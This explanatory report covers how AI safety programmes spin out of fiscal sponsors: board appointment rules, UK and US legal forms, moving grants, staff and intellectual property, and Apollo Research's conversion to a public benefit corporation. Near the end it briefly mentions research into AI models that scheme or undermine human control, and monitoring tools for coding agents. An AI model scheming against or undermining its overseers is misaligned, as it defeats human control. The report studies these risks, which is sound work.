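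The new board controls the new organisation from the day it is created, but controls the programme only once the host transfers it. Nonprofit Law Blog describes the usual order of steps for a Model A project. The party that signed the sponsorship agreement, often a steering committee, gives notice that it wants to leave. The new nonprofit then sets up its governance and applies for tax exemption while the project continues under the host. Soon after the exemption is granted, all the parties agree to end the sponsorship, and the new board takes control of the project on the transfer date.

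During this period, the same people may sit on the advisory board, the steering committee and the new board. They need to record which role they are acting in, since an instruction from the new board has no legal force inside the host. Nonprofit Law Blog advises against giving the new nonprofit exactly the same name as the project before the transfer. Donors could otherwise give to the wrong organisation, and a state regulator might treat the confusion as a sign of fraud.

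### Who the directors answer to

Founders, funders and hosts all have reasons to want a board that favours them. Founders may choose people who would never dismiss them, funders may want a seat in return for a grant, and a host can delay the transfer until it approves of the proposed members. Excluding all of them would still be a mistake, because founders know who understands the research and a host must satisfy itself that the new organisation is fit to receive charitable assets.

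One solution is to separate the power to suggest directors from the power to appoint them. Suppose a new board will have seven members. Anyone may suggest candidates, but a panel of three appoints the directors. The founders, the host and researchers at other institutions each choose one panel member, and at least two panel members must agree on each appointment. No more than two of the seven directors may work for the programme, the host or a funder that provides over a fifth of the income, and none of these may have more than one seat. The host can object to the finished board only on grounds listed in the sponsorship agreement, such as a missing tax exemption or a lack of financial expertise.

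Directors' terms of office matter as much as their appointments. If all seven directors serve for three years and leave together, the people who arranged the first board can arrange the second. Their influence fades if two or three seats come up each year and nobody may serve more than two terms. The directors also need protection from removal, such as a rule that dismissing one requires the votes of five of the other six. Otherwise, a founder with three allies on the board could remove the other three.

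Such rules have limits. A funder that provides most of the income can influence the board without having a seat, because every director knows the organisation depends on its money. People also change jobs often in AI safety, which is a small field, so a candidate with no current link to the founders or the funder may have worked for one of them last year or hope to work for one next year. Publishing each director's past employers and funders would at least let outsiders judge how close the links are.

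### Comparing the legal forms

A US nonprofit corporation with 501(c)(3) status has no owners. A UK charity can be a charitable company, which registers with both Companies House and the Charity Commission, or a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), which deals only with the Commission. A public benefit corporation has shareholders and can raise investment. An organisation can also pair two legal entities, most often a charity and a company.

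| Form | Who controls it | Money it can raise | How easily it can change | Registration in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 501(c)(3) | Its board, unless the bylaws give members a vote | Tax-deductible gifts, grants, fees | Hard, because its assets must stay charitable | 80% of full applications decided within 191 days |
| UK charitable company | Its trustees, whom the members can usually remove | Gifts with UK tax relief, grants, fees | Can become a CIO, but its assets must stay charitable | Company in days, charity registration in weeks or months |
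| UK CIO | Its trustees, with or without a wider membership | As for a charitable company | Hard, and it cannot convert directly into a company | Does not exist until the Commission registers it |
| PBC | Directors whom the shareholders elect | Investment, loans, fees, some grants | Shareholders can usually vote to drop the public purpose | Usually days |
| Paired entities | Depends on who appoints each board | Both gifts and investment, if one entity is a company with shares | One entity can close or change without the other | As long as the slower entity takes |

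Incorporating takes less time than getting charity status. In *Fiscal sponsorship, ops support, or incubation?*, the co-founders of an AI safety nonprofit pass on advice that an operations firm can register an entity within a couple of weeks. The Charity Commission made 80 per cent of its decisions on registration, permission and advice within 30 working days in the year to March 2026, down from 86 per cent the year before, according to the law firm Stone King (2026). Registration alone may well be slower, since successful applicants in an earlier year waited 47 working days on average, according to ICAEW's *Registering as a charity*.

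The Charity Commission's *Casework and registrations data* (2026) records 11,759 applications and 4,650 new charities over the same year. Stone King's *Charity Commission caseload issues continue* points out that it is unclear how many of the other 60 per cent the Commission rejected, how many the applicants withdrew and how many were still waiting at the end of the year. A UK programme should nevertheless allow time for a second attempt. A charitable company has an advantage here over a CIO because it can open a bank account and sign contracts while it waits for charity status.

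Changing from a company to a charity is easier than changing back. The Charity Commission's *An evolving charity sector* (2025) attributes the rise in applications partly to community interest companies, a British form of social enterprise, that want to become charities. A charity that wants to become a business cannot simply give its assets to investors, because it has to use them, or their full value, for charitable purposes. A group that might later sell software or evaluations therefore loses options by becoming a charity first. But a charitable host can transfer its programme's money to another charity far more easily than to a company with shareholders, which gives the programme a reason to become a charity.

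The main risk of a PBC is that its shareholders may come to care more about returns than about the research. To guard against this, the founders can keep a majority of the votes, reserve board seats for people who protect the purpose, as Apollo Research has done with its mission directors, or put the shares in the hands of nonprofits. Nonprofits own Sunflower Services (2025), a PBC that bought the fiscal sponsorship business of Arabella Advisors, a US consultancy, in November 2025. Nonprofit ownership removes pressure from private investors, but the group also loses much of the access to capital that makes a PBC attractive.

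### The two entities of 80,000 Hours

When 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures, it set up two UK entities. It describes 80,000 Hours Limited as a nonprofit that houses the website, podcast, job board, advice service and operations. The 80,000 Hours Foundation is a registered charity that handles donations and owns the intellectual property. Donors can therefore give to a charity, while a separate body with its own board does the daily work.

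The foundation has considerable power under this arrangement because it owns what the operating company publishes and receives the donations that fund the work, and it could in principle withhold both. But the operating company has the staff and expertise, and the foundation could not keep its website up to date without them. Each can therefore put pressure on the other, but only if their boards are willing to disagree.

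The operating company started with five directors and the foundation with three trustees. Anna Weldon, the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat on both boards. One shared member helps the boards coordinate and cannot outvote the others on either. But if the company and the foundation negotiated over money or the use of the name, she would have a duty to both sides. If she withdrew from the foundation's decision, only two trustees would be left to make it.

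The membership also shows how hard it is to find outsiders in a small field. Two of the foundation's three trustees had links to its former host, Effective Ventures. Weldon had been on the host's board, and Susan Shi was still its general counsel. One director of the operating company worked for Open Philanthropy and had earlier managed 80,000 Hours' advice service. People from the former host also brought useful knowledge of the contracts and assets that had just moved.

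The announcement names the members of both boards but not who chose them or can remove them. If the foundation appoints the company's directors, it controls the company. If each board elects its own successors, the two organisations are legally independent. Finding out which is true would require reading their governing documents.

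## Leaving the host: money, staff and intellectual property

Setting up a new organisation does not take a programme out of its host. The money, staff and research each move by their own legal route. Some transfers need only the host's signature, while others also depend on a funder, a supplier or an immigration office. For a Model A programme, the main steps are:

| Step | Who decides | What the host can do |
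|---|---|---|
| Agree to separate | Host's board and whoever signed the sponsorship agreement | Refuse, unless the agreement includes a right to leave |
| Create the new entity | Founders and the registering authorities | Very little |
| Move restricted grants | Host, and the funder if its terms require consent | Delay, or refuse an unsuitable recipient |
| Re-employ the staff | New entity and each employee | Hold staff to their notice periods |
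| Transfer contracts | Host, new entity and the other party | Delay or withhold its signature |
| Transfer data | Host, within privacy law | Delay or refuse |
| Transfer research, software and name | Host | Refuse, or ask for payment |
| Close the accounts | Host | Delay |

A Model C grantee already has its own staff, contracts and research, so it mainly needs to arrange what happens to the money still in the host's fund.

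### Moving the money, people and work

The host and the programme need to list every grant with its unspent balance and terms, and then write to the funders. A funder can let the host pass the balance to the new organisation, or it can take the money back and make a new grant. The second option is slower because the new organisation may have to apply for the grant.

A host that hands over a programme's unspent money will probably want to use what the Astera Institute calls an exit grant, which has its own grant agreement. Some hosts make these grants only to organisations with 501(c)(3) status. A programme without that status can wait for it or arrange the extra checks and reports that a grant to a non-charity requires. If the host refuses to make an exit grant, the programme may have to stay until it has spent the money. With $900,000 left and costs of $150,000 a month, that would take six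 months.

Staff usually resign from the host on an agreed date, and the new entity employs them from the next day. In the UK, when an activity passes from one employer to another, employment law often transfers its staff automatically on their existing terms. The founders may have little experience as employers, because a host can do much of the hiring. According to Impala, Rethink Priorities' sponsorship team directly recruited 42 of the 71 project staff it had taken on by the end of 2023.

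Visas take longer to arrange, because a work visa is normally tied to one employer and the host cannot transfer it. In the UK, the new organisation needs its own licence to sponsor workers. In the United States, universities and some research nonprofits can sponsor H-1B visas for skilled workers outside the annual limit. A researcher who got a visa this way may have to enter the annual lottery if the new employer is a company or a nonprofit that does not qualify for this exemption. The founders should check this before they choose a legal form and before anyone resigns.

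Some suppliers will change the payment details on a contract, while others insist on cancelling it and signing a new one. The programme may also have to tell people that a new organisation will hold their personal data, and the Astera Institute suggests legal advice if the data covers sensitive subjects such as health or ethnicity. If a group tests AI models and its host signed the confidentiality agreements, the AI companies would probably need to approve the transfer of any unpublished results.

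The host's board also has to agree to transfer the research, software and name. If the new organisation is a charity with similar purposes, the host can usually donate them to it. The new organisation can use any code the programme has released under an open-source licence without the host's agreement, so a dispute would mostly concern unpublished work and the name. Losing the name could do more harm than losing the unpublished work to a young group whose reputation depends on a few well-known papers.

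The host settles the accounts last. It can give only a tentative balance until it has paid the final invoices, so some of the money may arrive weeks or months after the staff have left.

### What an exit clause should fix

The Astera Institute says that projects often sign a separate exit agreement but do not strictly need one, because an employment contract with an end date is enough for the legal separation. That may be true for staff, but such a contract does not determine who gets the money, the software or the name.

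Founders have the best chance of agreeing the terms of leaving before they join, when the host still wants the project and nobody is upset. The exit clause should name who can give notice, how long the notice lasts and what kinds of organisation can take over the programme. It should say what happens to unrestricted money, and let the new organisation use the research and the name from the transfer date even if the paperwork is late. It should also set deadlines. The host could, for instance, have 14 days to write to funders, and 90 days after the transfer to finish the accounts, while holding back no more than 5 per cent of the balance.

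The host must stay free to refuse an unsuitable successor, but it can promise to give its reasons and to consider another recipient. If the founders might want to form a company, the clause should also specify how the two sides will value the research and who will choose the valuer.

### A worked transfer

In this hypothetical example, a US host holds $3 million for a Model A programme that will leave on 30 June. The new organisation is a charity that already has its tax exemption. The $3 million consists of:

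- $1.8 million restricted to the programme, of which $1.3 million came from a foundation that must consent to any transfer and $0.5 million from smaller donors
- $0.7 million of unrestricted money that the host has set aside for the programme
- $0.5 million owed on contracts, of which $0.3 million is for finished work and $0.2 million for cloud computing that the programme has yet to use

| Money | Who decides | Earliest date | What can move |
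|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grant | Foundation and host | 1 July | $1.3 million |
| Smaller restricted gifts | Host | 1 July | $0.5 million |
| Unrestricted money | Host, unless the agreement already promises it | 30 September, after the final accounts | $0.7 million |
| Cloud computing contract | Host and the cloud provider | 1 July | $0.2 million, with the contract |
| Bills for finished work | Nobody, because the host must pay them | Never | Nothing |

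If everyone agrees, $2.7 million moves to the new charity and the host pays the remaining $0.3 million to suppliers. The charity then has $2.5 million to spend on salaries and other costs, which will last almost 17 months at $150,000 a month.

Suppose instead that the foundation asks for its money back, the host keeps the unrestricted money and the cloud provider will not transfer the contract. Only the $0.5 million from smaller donors moves, which covers little more than three months of spending. Nobody has broken the law, and the founders' monthly statements could have shown the same $3 million in both cases.

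The unrestricted money is the easiest to misjudge. The host's accounts may list it under the programme's name, but the host's board can normally spend it on something else unless the sponsorship agreement says otherwise. It is also the obvious source for paying late bills, so if a forgotten invoice for $60,000 arrives in August, the final payment falls to $640,000.

If the new organisation were a company with shareholders, the host could not simply give it any of the $2.5 million. The host could pay the company for specific charitable research and check the results, but the company could not treat the money as capital to spend as it liked.

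### Two planned departures

Sentient Futures, a group concerned with AI's effects on animals and other sentient beings, began as a programme called AI for Animals inside Hive, a community organisation for animal advocates. It became a separate legal entity about a year and a half later, as its focus moved away from Hive's.

Hive's leaders at first leaned towards keeping the programme permanently, but changed their minds after experienced operations staff told them that long-term sponsorship can become a heavy burden for a small charity. They found making and discussing the decision the hardest part, because they worried about both teams and about how supporters would react. Once both sides had committed, they worked through a shared plan with tasks, owners and deadlines.

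The separation took about nine months, although Hive's leaders think three to five would be enough in many cases. They had deliberately given Sentient Futures plenty of time. Even so, both teams underestimated the work, particularly separating their accounts and software, and Sentient Futures did most of it. Some funders and community members kept confusing the two organisations after the teams were clear about the split.

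FAR.AI's account, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, describes an orderly departure in which the two teams started moving activities only after the forum had obtained its own 501(c)(3) status. Exit grants were therefore possible from the start, and the staff had a new employer to join. Hive's leaders instead recommend separating the day-to-day work first and seeking tax exemption once both sides are sure about the split. This avoids paying for a legal structure that may prove unnecessary, but it suits a group with little money to transfer better than one with a large restricted grant.

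Both groups kept a personal link with their former hosts. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the Safe AI Forum's board in a personal capacity, and Constance Li, who runs Sentient Futures, stayed on Hive's board. Such links preserve knowledge that may be missing from the written plan, but they create a conflict of interest if the two organisations later disagree about money or data.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

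METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI left their hosts as nonprofits, but Apollo Research left Rethink Priorities to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). When Apollo Research announced itself in May 2023, with a team of eight researchers and engineers, it intended to leave its host after 6 to 12 months and named a PBC as one possible form. Its funding request from that summer, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, described a plan to become a PBC within a year.

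The move took much longer. Apollo Research (2026) announced it on 20 January 2026, about 32 months after the launch. Until then, donors paid Rethink Priorities and emailed to earmark the gift for Apollo. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a later one of $2,178,700. The two grants total about $3.7 million, so philanthropy had paid for a good part of the research by the time Apollo became a company.

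Apollo said it made the change mainly because demand for its research and evaluations was growing, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It also wanted to sell software, beginning with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. To pay for this, it raised a seed round (a young company's first large investment) led by the venture capital firm 50Y. Investors offered more than Apollo accepted, though it did not disclose the amount. Philanthropists would continue to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

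Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer to the new company, and then bought it from the nonprofit side at that price. Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit entity, but said that the remaining money would go to the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting other work on evaluations.

Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors, who must be independent of the company and its funders. Their mandate is to put the mission ahead of other considerations, whereas an ordinary PBC director has to weigh it against shareholders' interests. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who held one of the board's three seats at the time of the announcement. Mission directors would also hold a third of the votes on a six-member board, but only a quarter or a fifth on a board of four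 or five. The other directors can always outvote them unless Apollo gives them a veto, which the announcement does not mention. A mission director can still put an objection on record or resign publicly, and either could embarrass Apollo because its business is safety.

### Why a charity has to be paid

A charity's property must continue to serve charitable purposes. If a charity gave its software to a company, the shareholders could profit from donors' money, which is often given with tax relief. US law also penalises people with influence over a charity who receive more from it than they give in return. A sale at full value avoids both problems because the charity receives the software's worth in cash, which it must spend on its purposes.

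Early research is hard to value, however. Two honest valuers could easily disagree about whether a half-finished monitoring tool has a 10 per cent or a 25 per cent chance of becoming a product worth $20 million. If the tool is otherwise worthless, and ignoring the cost of finishing it, the first would value it at $2 million and the second at $5 million. If the second is right, a company that paid $2 million would gain $3 million at the charity's expense.

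An outside valuation is much better than a price set by the founders, but Apollo, the buyer, says it hired the valuer. Ideally, the charity selling the property should commission its own valuation, or at least agree to the choice of firm. Rethink Priorities may have checked the figure. Apollo has not published the price or the name of the firm, so donors cannot judge whether the nonprofit got a good deal.

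State attorneys general can step in when a conversion puts charitable assets at risk. OpenAI completed its change to a PBC in 2025 only after making concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, these included keeping a nonprofit foundation in charge. Apollo's purchase was far smaller, and officials are unlikely to examine every small transfer so closely. The host's board is therefore the main safeguard in most cases.

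Luthien, another AI safety nonprofit that is becoming a PBC, cites Apollo's conversion as its model but did not buy any intellectual property. Luthien considers that there was nothing to transfer, because its founders had assigned their work directly to the PBC when they incorporated it. That is right only if the founders owned the work, and in a Model A programme the host would own it. Luthien consulted each funder about the existing grants. Its charter allows for a director with a similar role to Apollo's mission directors, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline.

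### Greater scale or commercial pressure

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defended the commercial route in *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026), a personal essay published alongside the announcement. He expected AI systems to do more and more safety research, at which point computing power would limit what an organisation could achieve. He thought that a group could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on such work in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital usually moves faster than philanthropy. He also argued that selling a product would show how AI agents fail in real use, which is difficult to learn in a laboratory.

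Hobbhahn's argument about money looks weaker now than when he made it. Resolution's grant of up to $160 million was confirmed within six weeks, although other nonprofits cannot count on the same. There was a similar disagreement over Carol's *Don't default to nonprofit*, which argues that companies find it much easier to grow and lists Apollo as an example. A grantmaker replied that if far more philanthropic money becomes available, this may be the easiest time ever to found an ambitious nonprofit. Hobbhahn's point about learning from customers is probably the better reason to choose a company, because it does not depend on how much philanthropists give.

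Apollo's early warning is good evidence against the suspicion that it raised charitable money under false pretences. The large foundations knew that it might become a company, and at least one early supporter objected openly. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommended grants on the funding platform Manifund, wrote under Apollo's 2023 request that he would prefer a nonprofit to a company selling audits. Smaller donors may have known less, because Apollo's public donation page described a project that relied mainly on philanthropy and did not mention a conversion.

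A warning also does not reduce the commercial pressure that follows. In its 2023 launch post, Apollo wrote that it would ideally be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money, so that its financial incentives matched its safety goals. It saw "obvious perverse incentives" in trying to maximise profits from audits. Hobbhahn's essay also describes the danger of "getting pulled sideways". An AI company that buys safety tests may also ask for tests of what its models can do, or for environments for training them, and pay more for those. He worries that founders can almost always find an argument for why the more profitable choice will eventually help safety.

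One commenter, who was considering a similar business, feared that monitors would mainly make AI agents more reliable at work, and so make powerful models more profitable to develop. Apollo's side replied that faster coding by ordinary companies would hardly affect the most advanced research, to which developers already assign hundreds of people. Another reader advised founders not to look for the perfect safety product at the start, because successful companies often change direction and can return to safety later with more money. This is sensible business advice, but a group that followed it would be doing what Hobbhahn fears.

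The wider complaint that evaluators depend too much on AI companies applies to nonprofits as well. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, NPR's report from September 2026, describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies, and potential conflicts of interest. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, goes further, arguing that Apollo, METR and the UK AI Security Institute are not independent at all. AI companies decide who gets access to their models, and the adviser reports hearing from insiders that they cannot criticise the companies publicly for fear of losing that access. The essay also objects to staff moving between evaluators and AI companies. Several readers replied that experts are scarce and that critics should judge evaluators by their work instead of their friends and former employers, though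 one accepted that the fear of losing access was a serious problem.

Apollo had that problem before it became a company, and METR has it as a nonprofit. Apollo's conversion added a product to sell and investors who expect a return. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Apollo would be in a somewhat similar position if it sold monitoring software to a developer whose models it was testing. The conflict rules that Apollo published before the conversion do not mention software sales.

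A product could also bias Apollo in the opposite direction, because alarming findings about AI agents would help to sell a tool for monitoring them. Neither bias requires dishonesty, and the two may not cancel out, because Apollo would have a reason to go easy on a developer that buys a lot of its software and to play up the risks of other developers' agents.

Apollo does not appear to have abandoned research for sales since January 2026, though the record is short. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that its main research priority had moved from testing current models to studying why future ones might scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Few customers would pay for this kind of basic research. But Apollo had also set up a monitoring team and launched Watcher, a product that lets companies block or analyse the actions of their coding agents.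 If sales grow quickly, Apollo will find it harder to balance research with commercial work.

Apollo's independence faced a test in November, when *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

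Within three weeks the two sides were arguing in public. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the plan, that the evaluators could examine OpenAI's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

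Apollo criticised one of the most important companies it works with, and its investors did not stop it, which is better evidence of independence than a written policy. Talks about access were still going on, so the criticism may also have been a way of bargaining. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, judged the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.
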